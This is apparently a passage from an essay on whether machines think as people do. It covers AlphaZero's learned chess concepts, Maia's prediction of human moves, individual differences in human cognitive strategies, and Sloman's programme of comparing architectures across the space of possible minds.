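A program can learn without people and still end up with some of their ideas. AlphaZero discovered the twelve most popular human openings during training and played each often. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in the network itself.

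McGrath and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units, which researchers fit to predict something they can measure independently. The team took concepts such as mobility (how freely the pieces can move) from the evaluation functions of conventional chess programs, and fitted a probe for each concept at every stage of the network and at many points in its training. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's internal activity than from the raw position, which suggests that the network was computing something close to them.

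Early in training, the network's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on material, meaning which pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important only later. Human beginners also tend to count pieces first, but the program's openings developed differently from how they did in the history of human play. In a second training run, the network learned the concepts in much the same order, so the order probably depends more on the game than on chance.

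This is good evidence that chess itself favours certain concepts, as the physics of flight favours the aerofoil, but weaker evidence that AlphaZero uses them as people do. McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe can show a correlation but not that the network relies on the concept when it picks a move. The probes also recovered the concepts only incompletely.

More recent work suggests that the resemblance may fade deeper in a network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien. It is also possible that the last layers discard information that isn't needed to choose a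 move.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If AlphaZero has concepts that people lack, people might be able to learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such concepts and teach them to four of the world's best players, all current or former holders of a world championship title.

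They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero had chosen with worse lines that its search had also considered. They then looked for the simplest direction along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the others at every step. Such a direction might correspond to a reason for choosing that line, but it might also be useless or already familiar to people, so they applied two filters.

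Schut and colleagues first tested whether each concept could be taught to another program. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then filtered for novelty, keeping a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from those of grandmasters, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. A "new" concept here is therefore one that is poorly represented in a sample of human games, as AlphaZero's network encodes them, but not necessarily one that no human player knows.

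Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The grandmasters got no verbal explanation and no names for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
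| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square in a single move. AlphaZero first put it on a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved.

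All four players improved, but the sample is tiny and no comparison group solved both sets without seeing the solutions. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about once in 18 tries. The later puzzles may also have been easier, although Schut and colleagues divided them at random. They also acknowledge that the players may only have learned to expect strange moves, and they call the result a proof of concept.

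If the improvement was real, part of the difference between AlphaZero and a grandmaster is what each has learned. A person can adopt an idea from the machine without searching 80,000 positions a second.

### Maia and the prediction of human moves

Deep Blue and AlphaZero were built to win, whereas Maia was built to play the move a person would play. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, adapted AlphaZero's kind of network to make nine versions of Maia, one for each band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900. They trained each version on 12 million games from the website Lichess. A rating is a number that goes up when a player wins and down when they lose, and the average on Lichess was about 1525. Maia takes in the position and the last few moves and, without searching through possible future moves, outputs the move that a player in its band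 is most likely to make.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then measured how often each program chose the move that a person had actually played, in games it had not seen in training:

| Program | Best match with human moves | Rating band it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 15 levels deep | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Strongest version of Leela | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on the 1100 band | 50.8% | 1200 |
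| Maia trained on the 1900 band | 52.9% | 1900 |

Chess apps often weaken an engine for human opponents by limiting how far ahead it looks. The engine then loses more, but it doesn't play like a weak person. Of the Stockfish versions tested, the one that searched deepest was best at predicting people's moves, even those of fairly weak players. Each version of Maia was best at predicting the moves of players near the level it had learned from. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did.

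Adding a small tree search to Maia made its predictions five to ten percentage points less accurate. De Groot's players clearly looked ahead, so this result doesn't show that people choose moves without doing so. The added search looks for winning moves, which are often not the ones people find. Maia can predict the result of a person's thinking without going through the same steps, so even perfect predictions would establish only weak equivalence.

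No program can match every human move, because people with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. The most accurate predictor is now Maia-3. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 884,049 positions from fast online games. It matched 57.1% of the players' moves, compared with 55.9% for the previous best program and 51.6% for the original Maia.

Monroe and colleagues also used the same network design in Leela, which added more than 100 points to its rating. Leela went on to beat Stockfish in the final of the TCEC Cup 11, a major computer chess tournament. The two networks differ in size, but mainly in their training. Maia-3 learned to predict moves from human games, while Leela's network learned from the results of its own search. So the same network design can produce either human-like or superhuman play.

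Maia-3 can also imitate players of different strengths without any change to its weights, because it takes the player's rating as an extra input. The network represents this rating as a point on a line between a very weak player and a very strong one. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that the network uses deeper layers when the rating is higher. It apparently processes the same position differently depending on the strength of the player it is imitating, somewhat as a person can switch strategies.

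Researchers have also trained such networks to imitate individuals. According to *Matilda* (2026), training Maia further on one person's games made it match that person's moves four or five percentage points more often, but this required at least 5,000 of their games. A newer method, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games. The gains are modest, but they show that players have consistent habits that their ratings don't capture.

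## How people differ in the way they think

People often think in different ways, even when the task is as simple as counting. Whether a machine thinks as people do depends partly on these differences.

As a graduate student at Princeton, the physicist Richard Feynman wanted to know what sets the pace when someone counts silently. In *It's as Simple as One, Two, Three*, Feynman (1988) recalls that he took about 48 seconds to count to 60, almost every time. He ran up and down the stairs to raise his heart rate, but his pace stayed the same. He could read a newspaper while counting, but he could not talk. He also had trouble counting his socks for the laundry, because he was already using his "counting machine", so he arranged them in geometrical patterns instead.

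When Feynman said at breakfast that he could read but not talk while counting in his head, John Tukey, who later became a famous statistician, didn't believe him. Tukey bet that Feynman could not read while counting, and that he could talk while counting. Feynman read from a book, called out at 60 after his usual 48 seconds, and told the others what he had read. Tukey recited "Mary had a little lamb" and finished exactly on his own usual time. Feynman was saying the numbers to himself, which kept him from talking, while Tukey was watching an imagined tape with numbers on it go by, which kept him from reading.

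The two men were weakly equivalent as counters, but they used different representations. Feynman later found a third method, counting on his fingers, which let him read aloud at the same time. He tried to count by only imagining the feeling of moving his fingers, but never managed it.

Feynman thought this test was better than asking people how they count, because it tests what they can and can't do while counting. He called it "absolute", which is too strong, because he was describing only two people, many years later, and we know about the imagined tape only from Tukey's description. But the others at the table could check that Feynman could read while counting and that Tukey could talk.

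Psychologists use the same reasoning in dual-task experiments. Logie (2023), in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, describes an early example in which Baddeley and Hitch asked people to remember letters or digits while doing a reasoning or comprehension task. With three items to remember, people did both tasks as well as they did either alone. With six, they did worse at both, presumably because both tasks drew on the same limited resource.

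### Checking a sentence against a picture

A laboratory experiment found a split like the one between Feynman and Tukey without relying on people's descriptions of their own thinking. MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews (1978), in *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships*, tested 70 students. Each student read a sentence such as PLUS IS NOT ABOVE STAR, pressed a key when ready, and then saw a plus sign and a star, one above the other. The student then pressed one of two keys to mark the sentence true or false of the picture. A computer recorded how long the student spent on the sentence and on the picture.

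The leading theory of this task was a verbal one by the psychologists Carpenter and Just. It held that people turn both the sentence and the picture into statements and compare them part by part, starting again whenever they find a mismatch. If a true sentence without "not" takes *k* units of time, a false one takes *k* + 1. A false sentence with "not" takes *k* + 4, and a true one takes *k* + 5. The measured times for the four kinds of sentence should therefore lie on a straight line when plotted against these values.

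The average times for all 70 students fitted this prediction fairly well, and a straight line accounted for 89% of the variation between the four kinds. But the correlation between the theory's predictions and an individual student's times ranged from 0.998, which is almost perfect, to −0.877, which is close to the opposite of the prediction. MacLeod and colleagues picked out 43 students whom the theory fitted well and 16 whom it fitted badly, with the other 11 in between.

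| Group | Students | Time on the sentence | Time on the picture | Verbal test score | Spatial test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good fit to the verbal theory | 43 | 1,652 ms | 1,210 ms | 53 | 49 |
| Poor fit to the verbal theory | 16 | 2,579 ms | 651 ms | 56 | 60 |

Students in the second group spent no longer on the picture when the sentence contained "not". MacLeod and colleagues concluded that these students turned the sentence into a mental image before pressing the key, then compared that image with the picture on the screen. That would explain why they spent almost a second longer on the sentence than the first group did, and only about half as long on the picture.

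People were sorted only by the pattern of their picture times across the four kinds of sentence. The groups also differed in the time they spent on the sentence and their overall speed on the picture, as the two strategies predict. Because neither measure was used in the sorting, these differences keep the argument from being circular. Sorting people by how well they fit a theory guarantees that one group will fit it, so that fit alone would not be evidence for the theory.

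The test scores are further evidence, because the students had taken those tests at least two years earlier. Scores were available for only 39 of the 59 students in the two groups. In the first group, students with higher verbal scores were faster on the picture, and spatial ability made almost no difference once MacLeod and colleagues allowed for verbal ability. In the second group, spatial ability predicted speed and verbal ability did not.

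The task can also influence which strategy people use. Tversky (1975), in *Pictorial Encoding of Sentences in Sentence-Picture Comparison*, found that people encoded a sentence verbally when the picture appeared alongside it, and pictorially when the picture came later.

### Strategies on a shared architecture

The students may have been using different strategies on the same cognitive architecture, so these results don't show that they had different kinds of mind. The team's next experiment suggests that the differences were mostly in strategy.

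Mathews, Hunt and MacLeod (1980), in *Strategy Choice and Strategy Training in Sentence-Picture Verification*, tested 32 students over three days. On the first day, the students did the task however they liked. Of the 32, 21 used the verbal strategy and 11 used the pictorial one. On the second day, the experimenters told half the students to use words and half to use pictures, and on the third day they swapped the instructions.

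Most of the students could use either strategy when asked. When they followed the verbal instructions, they spent 961 milliseconds on the sentence and 1,226 on the picture. When they followed the pictorial instructions, they spent 2,515 milliseconds on the sentence and 559 on the picture. The strategy a student had chosen on the first day did not reliably affect their later speed with either one.

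Six students did not fully acquire the pictorial strategy, and their times on the picture still depended on whether the sentence had contained "not". All six had used words on the first day and scored below the median on a test of spatial ability. More practice might have helped. In a pilot study, two people who at first seemed unable to use the pictorial strategy could do so after two days of training.

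Spatial ability hardly predicted whether students chose to use pictures on the first day. Six of the 16 with high spatial scores did, and so did five of the 16 with low scores. The link between ability and choice may therefore be weaker than it looked in the 1978 experiment. However, Mathews and colleagues point out that they admitted only students with average verbal scores, which may have hidden the link.

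These results are compatible with proposals that all human minds have one architecture, such as the Common Model of Cognition. However, some differences between people are not differences of strategy. Logie describes a patient, KF, who could repeat back only two spoken items after a head injury but remembered past events normally. Other patients can repeat items normally but have trouble remembering past events. KF had lost the use of part of the architecture and could not regain it by changing strategy.

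### How an average can describe nobody

An average taken over people who use different strategies can be seriously misleading. Suppose that four people do two sums in their heads. Anna and Ben add in columns, so carrying slows them down on 29 + 38. Cara and Dev round to the nearest ten, which makes 29 + 38 the easier sum. Their times, in seconds, might look like this:

| Person | 25 + 34 | 29 + 38 |
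|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Ben | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Cara | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Dev | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 |

On average, the two sums take equally long, so carrying appears to make no difference. But nobody took three seconds over either sum. None of the four people looked up the answers in a mental table, though a psychologist who saw only the averages might conclude that they did, because a lookup would take equally long for both sums. Testing 4,000 people in the same proportions would make the averages more precise, but they would still be just as misleading.

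A minority is even easier to miss. If three people out of four added in columns, taking two seconds over the first sum and four over the second, and the fourth person's times were the reverse, the averages would be 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. Those averages look like column addition with less extra time for carrying. Similarly, most students in the sentence-picture experiment used words, so the averages fitted the verbal theory. On average, students spent about 1.9 seconds on the sentence and 1.0 on the picture, which matches neither of the two main groups.

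Logie argues that research on memory has often gone wrong in this way. When people recall a list of words in order, they usually do worse if the words sound alike or are long. The standard explanation is that they keep the words in mind by silently repeating them. Logie and his colleagues tested 252 volunteers and found both effects in the averages, but 43% of the volunteers did not reliably show both.

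Some of that 43% may be noise, since a short test can easily miss a real effect in one person. But the exceptions followed a pattern. People who said they silently repeated the words showed the effects, while people who said they relied on images or meanings did not. So the standard explanation seems to apply to people who rehearse, but not to everyone.

The same person can also change methods when conditions change. In another experiment that Logie describes, 20 people had to remember sequences of letters, including whether each was a capital. Some letters, such as K and k, look alike in both cases, unlike R and r. Fourteen people did worse with the look-alike letters when they could rehearse silently, and all 20 did worse with them when they had to keep repeating an irrelevant word aloud. At least some of them apparently relied more on how the letters looked once they could no longer easily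 say them to themselves.

The problem affects research on arithmetic too. Logie mentions a study in which children used several strategies for mental addition. The study suggested that psychologists may have disagreed about the right model because each model was correct for some of the children.

### Mental rotation without mental images

In a mental rotation task, people see two drawings of three-dimensional objects at different angles and decide whether the objects have the same shape. Most people take longer the further apart the angles are, as if they were turning an image in their minds.

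Logie describes a review that combined many brain-imaging studies and linked this task to nearly every area of the brain. He suggests that the imaging results may be unreliable, or that people do the task in different ways that involve different brain networks. Both could be true. Combining enough studies will also pick up some areas by chance, so this finding is weak evidence by itself.

His team therefore compared people who reported vivid mental images with people who reported few or none. Both groups took longer as the angle increased, at least up to 100 degrees, and those with few or no images were slower overall. These times could mean that the slower group used the same method less efficiently, but the brain scans point more towards different methods, because each group activated some areas that the other did not.

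Some people report that they cannot form mental images, which researchers call aphantasia. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (Jin, Hsu and Li, 2024), most studies identify it with a 16-item questionnaire about how vivid a person's images are. In one study, 0.8% of people reported no imagery on any item, and 3.9% scored in the range for absent or dim imagery.

In the studies that Jin and colleagues reviewed, people with aphantasia were about as accurate at mental rotation as other people, and in some cases more accurate. If mental rotation required a conscious mental image, they should have done badly at it. However, several studies found that they took longer.

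A man known as MX seems to have done mental rotation differently from most people. According to Logie, MX had used mental images throughout his working life as a quantity surveyor, then suddenly lost them after a heart procedure. He could no longer picture his wife's face, but he still did well on tests of memory, including visual memory. In a mental rotation test, ten people of similar age and occupation took longer as the angle increased, as people usually do, except that they were quicker at 180 degrees. MX's response times rose up to 40 degrees and then stayed roughly level until 160. He was slower overall but just as accurate. He said that he compared the angles between the objects by eye, which would explain why extra rotation made so little difference.

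Other people without mental images may use different methods. Jin and colleagues describe a patient who imagined following a path through an object, using his own body as the reference point. They also note that people blind from birth or early childhood can do complex spatial tasks as well as sighted people.

Two methods can even produce similar speed and accuracy. Xue, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Uncovering the cognitive processes underlying mental rotation*, told people to rotate the left-hand figure in some trials and the right-hand one in others. Speed and accuracy did not differ reliably between the two instructions, but a statistical model of people's eye movements could identify which instruction they were following 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

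People with aphantasia may really lack images, or they may only describe them differently, since one person may call "dim" what another would call "vivid". Jin and colleagues cite a study in which people with aphantasia did as well as others on a test of imagined sound, although most of them had said they were bad at imagining sounds.

Some of the evidence does not depend on what people say about their images. When each eye is shown a different picture, people tend to see one picture at a time. Imagining one of the pictures beforehand usually makes people more likely to see it, but this has very little effect on people with aphantasia. Their pupils also respond to real light but not to imagined light. MX's unusual response times are behavioural evidence too, although his account of how he produced them is self-report.

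Some people with aphantasia may form images without being aware of them, as the philosopher Bence Nanay has suggested. One study found traces of imagery in the visual cortex of people who reported none, but another tested for both conscious and unconscious effects of imagery and found neither. Either way, aphantasia seems to be more than a choice of strategy, because MX could not decide to have mental images again, whereas the students in the sentence-picture experiments could mostly switch strategies when asked.

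### People who report little inner speech

When Feynman was 11 or 12, he told a friend that thinking was just talking to yourself. The friend asked how he had described the odd shape of a car's crankshaft to himself, and Feynman realised that thoughts could also be visual. Some adults report hardly ever talking to themselves in their heads.

*Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) compared 46 adults who reported low levels of inner speech with 47 who reported high levels. In one task, described in BBC Science Focus' *What your life would be like without an inner voice*, people saw pairs of pictures, such as a sock and a clock, and judged whether the names of the objects rhymed. The group reporting less inner speech was slower and less accurate, and also did worse on a test of verbal working memory.

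The groups did not differ when they had to switch quickly between tasks or tell very similar figures apart, according to the University of Copenhagen (2024). Earlier research had suggested that inner speech helps with both. Nedergaard thinks people without an inner voice may have learned other strategies. For example, some participants said they tapped a different finger for each type of task.

The differences in memory and rhyming are behavioural, so they don't depend on how well people describe their own experience. But the low group may have scored lower because it used the same process less well. The equal scores on the other tasks are a better hint that the group used a different process, though the only description of what people did instead comes from their own reports.

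Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the term anendophasia for a lack of inner speech, which led to a dispute. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the behavioural results but considers the conclusion that some people have no inner speech at all unfounded. A later commentary, *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, argues that anendophasia is an experience and not a theoretical construct. If so, a low score on a rhyming test can't establish that someone lacks inner speech, and researchers need faithful descriptions of what people experience from moment to moment. Even if everyone has some inner speech, there is still evidence that people differ in their use of it.

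### Human differences and the range of possible minds

All of these people belong to one species, so we can learn only so much about machines from their differences. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that all humans fit into "a tiny little dot" on a map of possible minds, while two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Humans share a brain architecture, and he thinks members of a sexually reproducing species can't be too different from one another. The usual reason is that each child combines the genes of two parents, so complex machinery that depends on many genes will fail unless nearly everyone has those genes.

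Yudkowsky also illustrates how many minds are possible. Any claim about all minds whose design fits into a trillion bits has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. He therefore warns against saying that all minds do something, or that none do.

I think his warning is right, but his map is only an illustration, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two minds. Most strings of a trillion bits would not describe a mind. We also can't infer from the huge range of possible minds how many could do a particular task well, or which ones engineers are likely to find.

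Even if he is right about the dot, the differences inside it are large enough to matter when we compare machines with people. Suppose a program checks sentences against pictures, and a "not" in the sentence doesn't change how long it spends on the picture. In this respect it behaves like 16 of the 70 students of 1978, though not like the average one. Anyone who says that a machine does or doesn't think as people do should therefore say which people and on which task.

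Differences between people also give some support to the premise that different processes can achieve the same function. The verbal and pictorial strategies use different representations, and this changes how they work, so they seem to pass Shapiro's corkscrew test. But they may fail the stricter test he proposed with Polger, because it excludes ordinary variation between individuals.

But these differences can't show how far a machine could depart from human methods and still do the same things. Feynman and Tukey had the same kind of brain, as did everyone in these experiments, apart from the effects of injury and illness. Even if people were much more alike, machines might still work very differently from all of them. Evidence on that has to come from other kinds of mind, including machines deliberately built in different ways.

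## Why build several architectures and compare them

The research case for building such machines comes chiefly from Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who took up AI and worked for many years at the University of Birmingham. His 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, started from the variety of existing minds. Adults differ from infants, people differ from chimpanzees and mice, and identical computers can behave very differently if they run different programs. Sloman pictured a space of possible systems with many discontinuities, rather than a single boundary between things with minds and things without, or a smooth scale from one to the other. He thought researchers would learn more by finding those discontinuities than by arguing over which systems really have minds.

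According to Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, one such discontinuity occurs when a system gains a notation in which structures can contain other structures to any depth. For example, one machine might record that Ann is hungry, while another can also record that Ben thinks Cara knows that Ann is hungry. A faster processor would not give the first machine this ability. Sloman wanted philosophers to stop asking what a mind is and ask how many kinds there are, and how their architectures and abilities differ. Others have taken up his phrase "the space of possible minds", including Shanahan (2018), who applies it in *The Space of Possible Minds* to extraterrestrial minds and to kinds of intelligence that could have evolved but never did.

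### Design space and niche space

Sloman calls the range of possible architectures "design space." "Niche space" is the range of requirements that an architecture may have to meet, including those its environment imposes. He wanted researchers to explore both spaces and study which designs meet which requirements, and how well.

The three routes to 65 show why we need both spaces, since the best way to add depends on what the adding is for. If a machine only ever adds numbers up to 99 and has memory to spare, a table of sums works well. If the numbers can be any length, a table won't work but column addition will. For someone doing sums in their head at a market stall, rounding may be best.

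Sloman did not expect to find a single right architecture, and thought arguing about the correct measure of performance was "just silly", because different measures suit different goals. The Turing test covers a tiny part of niche space, the range of possible requirements for a design, so a machine could pass it easily and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner.

On this view, a comparison of architectures should produce a profile of each rather than a single score. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Sloman (2008) likens a good assessment to the more useful kind of consumer report, which describes how a product performs under various conditions and for various purposes.

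The same paper contains his central claim, that we cannot expect to understand all the trade-offs in the human design "unless we compare alternatives". For example, some mammals can walk, find the nipple and run with the herd shortly after birth, while a human infant can do very little. Someone who had only seen human infants might not realise there was anything to explain. Compared with a foal's abilities, their helplessness looks like one side of a trade-off between abilities that are ready at birth and a general capacity to learn, which takes longer to become useful but can eventually achieve much more.

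### The CogAff scheme

To compare architectures, researchers need a common way of describing them. Sloman (2001), in *Evolvable Biologically Plausible Visual Architectures*, offers a scheme called CogAff, short for cognition and affect. It divides a mind from input to output into perception, central processing and action. It also divides it into three layers, which Sloman thinks evolved at different times:

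- In the reactive layer, which is the oldest, an event triggers a response directly.
- The deliberative layer represents several possible actions, evaluates them and chooses one before doing anything.
- The self-monitoring layer, which Sloman calls meta-management, observes, evaluates and partly controls what the rest of the mind is doing.

Crossing the two divisions gives nine boxes. A person carrying a full tray across a crowded room might use all of them:

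| Layer | Perception | Central processing | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | Seeing that a friend looks worried | Noticing that you are getting flustered | Making yourself slow down |
| Deliberative | Seeing a gap between tables as a possible route | Comparing two routes to the door | Carrying out the plan to go left |
| Reactive | Picking up a shift in the scene as you sway | Linking the sway to a correction | Tightening the leg muscles |

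An insect may have only the bottom row. A fly that takes off when a shadow looms over it has to detect the shadow and move its wings, but it doesn't need to compare escape routes. According to Sloman, it also perceives without knowing that it perceives, because it cannot describe its own states. People have all three rows, though probably not at birth.

Both the fly and the person may also have an alarm system, which detects patterns that need an urgent response and can interrupt or redirect everything else. It has to be fast, so it is crude and prone to mistakes, though training may improve it.

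The scheme helps to explain why some parts of a mind might need others. Deliberation is slow and handles one thing at a time, so a mind that combines it with fast reactions may need a filter to keep minor events from interrupting it. Sloman suggests that such a filter is why soldiers in battle sometimes fail to notice injuries. The scheme can also distinguish designs that seem similar. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave his robots several layers of control, but each layer reacts directly to events, so his whole design belongs in the bottom row.

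CogAff leaves open what goes in each box and how the boxes connect, so it is not an architecture. Its divisions are also less clean than the table suggests. In *The SimAgent Toolkit*, Sloman concedes that perception and action overlap, as when you move your hand over a surface to feel its texture. He sketched a detailed human-like version with all three layers, but his colleagues and students built only fragments of it. Sloman also allows an architecture to grow during a lifetime, whereas Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird defined it as the fixed part of a mind.

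### A toolkit with no architecture built in

Someone who models a task in Soar or ACT-R works within its built-in architecture. Sloman's group wanted to vary the architecture itself, so between 1993 and about 2004 they developed SimAgent, a software toolkit designed not to favour any particular architecture.

In Sloman and Poli's *SIM AGENT*, simulated time advances in steps. In each step, every agent senses its surroundings and thinks before any agent acts or sends messages, so the order in which the program handles the agents generally makes no difference. An agent's mind consists of groups of if-then rules that read from and write to its internal memories, and a rule can pass part of its work to a neural network. The experimenter can add or remove groups of rules, or run some more often than others, so one agent can perceive quickly and plan slowly while another does the opposite.

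One of the first experiments used a simulated robot that had to follow the walls of a room with a block in it. The robot had eight crude distance readings and was hard to steer because, like a spacecraft with jets, it could only accelerate in two directions. Sloman and Poli gave it several groups of rules and switched them on in different combinations, always starting the robot from the same spot.

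With one neural network for avoiding obstacles and another for following walls, the robot kept getting distracted by the block. When a simple rule for approaching distant walls replaced the wall-following network, the robot repeatedly bounced off the walls. With both networks and the rule, it did much better but overshot some corners. Four extra rules for corners reduced this problem, but the robot still sometimes ended up stuck.

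This is the kind of comparison Sloman wanted, because it shows what each part contributes and which weakness remains without it. But Sloman and Poli showed the path from only one run of each version, so we can't tell how reliable the differences were. All the versions also belong in CogAff's bottom row, so they are close together in design space.

### Agents that get hungry

In a later experiment with repeated runs and a clearer contest, described in *Affect and Agent Control*, Scheutz and Sloman (2001) put two kinds of simulated agent in a flat world where food appeared at random places and later disappeared. Agents used energy constantly, and more when they moved. They died if they ran out of energy or touched a hazard or another agent. Those that lived long enough produced offspring.

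Each agent chose its direction by adding up two vectors,

*direction* = *a***S** + *b***F**,

where **S** summarises the hazards it could detect, **F** summarises the food it could smell, and *a* and *b* set how strongly each affects its movement. In the reactive agents *b* was constant, so they always headed for food. The other agents had one extra component, which changed *b* according to how much energy they had left. When they were full they tended to avoid food, and when they were low on energy they went for it. Scheutz and Sloman call this state hunger, on the grounds that it does the job that hunger does.

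Each run started with five agents of one kind, or five of each kind, and the result was the number of survivors after 10,000 steps. The averages come from ten runs in each condition. A world with 10 hazards of each type had 10 stationary and 10 moving hazards.

| Hazards of each type | Reactive agents alone | Hungry agents alone | Reactive agents in mixed groups | Hungry agents in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
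| 0 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The hungry agents did better everywhere, and in mixed groups they nearly always eliminated their rivals. The one sizeable exception is an average of 1.6 surviving reactive agents, which again matches no actual run. The spread of the results implies that 16 reactive agents survived in one run and none survived in the other nine.

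The extra component does not always make an agent better. When Scheutz and Sloman stopped the agents from breeding and measured either lifespan or the number of survivors, the reactive agents almost always did slightly better. Their explanation is that agents which ignore food while they are full spread out more, so their offspring face less competition nearby, an advantage that disappears without offspring. The hungry agents' lead also shrank when food was scarcer, because waiting until they were hungry to look for food then worked badly. When agents needed water as well as food, the hungry and thirsty ones did better even without breeding.

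A fairly small change to the niche can therefore reverse the ranking of the two designs. Few real cases could be this clear, because here the two agents differed in only one component and the experimenters controlled everything else about their world.

### Many methods inside one system

Sloman also worked on a different proposal that is easy to confuse with this one. In 2004 Marvin Minsky, Push Singh and Sloman published *The St. Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, about how to build a machine with common sense. They argued that each popular AI technique handled some class of problems well but did poorly at almost everything else, and that no technique would ever be the best. A machine with common sense would need many techniques, and knowledge of when to use each.

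The "causal diversity matrix" is a guide to choosing among problem-solving methods. It sorts problems by how many causes affect the outcome and how large an effect each cause has. Problems with few causes and small effects are easy. Neural networks and statistical methods work well when there are many causes with small effects, because they can add up weak evidence, as when thousands of points in a photograph each provide slight evidence of whose face it shows. When there are few causes with large effects, a program can use symbols to reason about them one by one, as when a lamp won't light because of the bulb, the fuse or the switch. Reasoning by analogy with earlier cases suits problems in between. Problems with many causes that all have large effects may be intractable.

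The advice to match methods to problems has held up better than the specific matches in the matrix. Long, exact reasoning would have fallen under symbolic methods, but Claude, a neural network, helped find the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which required that kind of reasoning. The program that checked the proof, however, was symbolic.

The 2004 proposal concerns variety inside one machine. Sloman argues on engineering grounds that a set of specialised modules, with another module that decides when to switch between them, may be much simpler than a single mechanism that has to cope with every situation. Such a machine has many strategies on a shared architecture, so researchers can use it to find out which method suits which problem. But they have to build more than one machine to find out what would happen with a different way of choosing between methods, or with none, because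 every method in a single machine depends on the same way of choosing.

Sloman distinguished his CogAff project from Minsky's work in a similar way. Minsky's 2006 book *The Emotion Machine* is a theory of the architecture of a typical human, while Sloman describes CogAff as an attempt to understand a space of architectures that various organisms might have.

### What researchers could learn

Comparing architectures could help separate the features a task requires from accidents of human evolution. For example, people can hold only a few items in short-term memory. Perhaps any mind that deliberates works best with a small short-term memory, or perhaps ours is small because brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Studying people is unlikely to settle the question, since nobody has a large short-term memory. A single machine that deliberated well with an enormous one would show that a small one isn't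 necessary. Showing that a feature *is* necessary is harder, because somebody may build a counterexample later. But the evidence gets stronger when designs that have little else in common all need it, as birds and aeroplanes both need aerofoils.

Learning about trade-offs is the benefit with the most experimental support so far. *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, Scheutz's review of about a decade of such work, reports on agents that could plan routes to food. Very simple planning did not benefit them, especially once the experimenters penalized them for the processing it required. This may be a clue to why so few species evolved a deliberative layer, though both the planners and their world were very simple.

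Scheutz turned the idea of charging for processing into a general measure. For a given task and environment, architecture *A* is better than architecture *B* if

Perf(*A*) / Cost(*A*) > Perf(*B*) / Cost(*B*).

Performance might be the number of survivors or games won. Resource use covers maintaining the architecture's parts, running its processes, and performing basic operations such as starting or stopping a process.

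The ratio can favor a program that performs badly but uses very little computing. Suppose one chess program wins 80 games out of 100 and uses 1,000 units of computing, while another wins 50 and uses 10. The second scores 5 and the first only 0.08, which seems reasonable if computing is scarce. But a third program that wins one game and uses a tenth of a unit would score 10, the highest of the three. Each ratio holds only for one task, one environment and one way of measuring performance and resource use, so Scheutz's measure is not the single overall score that Sloman wanted to avoid. A set of ratios for many tasks and environments would be much closer to a consumer report.

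The remaining benefit is for psychology. To test a theory that a certain mechanism produces a certain feature of human thought, researchers can build an architecture with the mechanism, then damage or remove it and see what changes. For example, some people with schizophrenia experience their own thoughts as coming from outside, and Sloman suggests that this might happen when the mechanism that distinguishes internally caused events from external ones goes wrong. If a working model developed the same symptom after the same damage, that would support the theory. A second architecture without any such mechanism would be a useful comparison, because if it also produced the symptom, the first result would be much weaker evidence.

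### Objections to the programme

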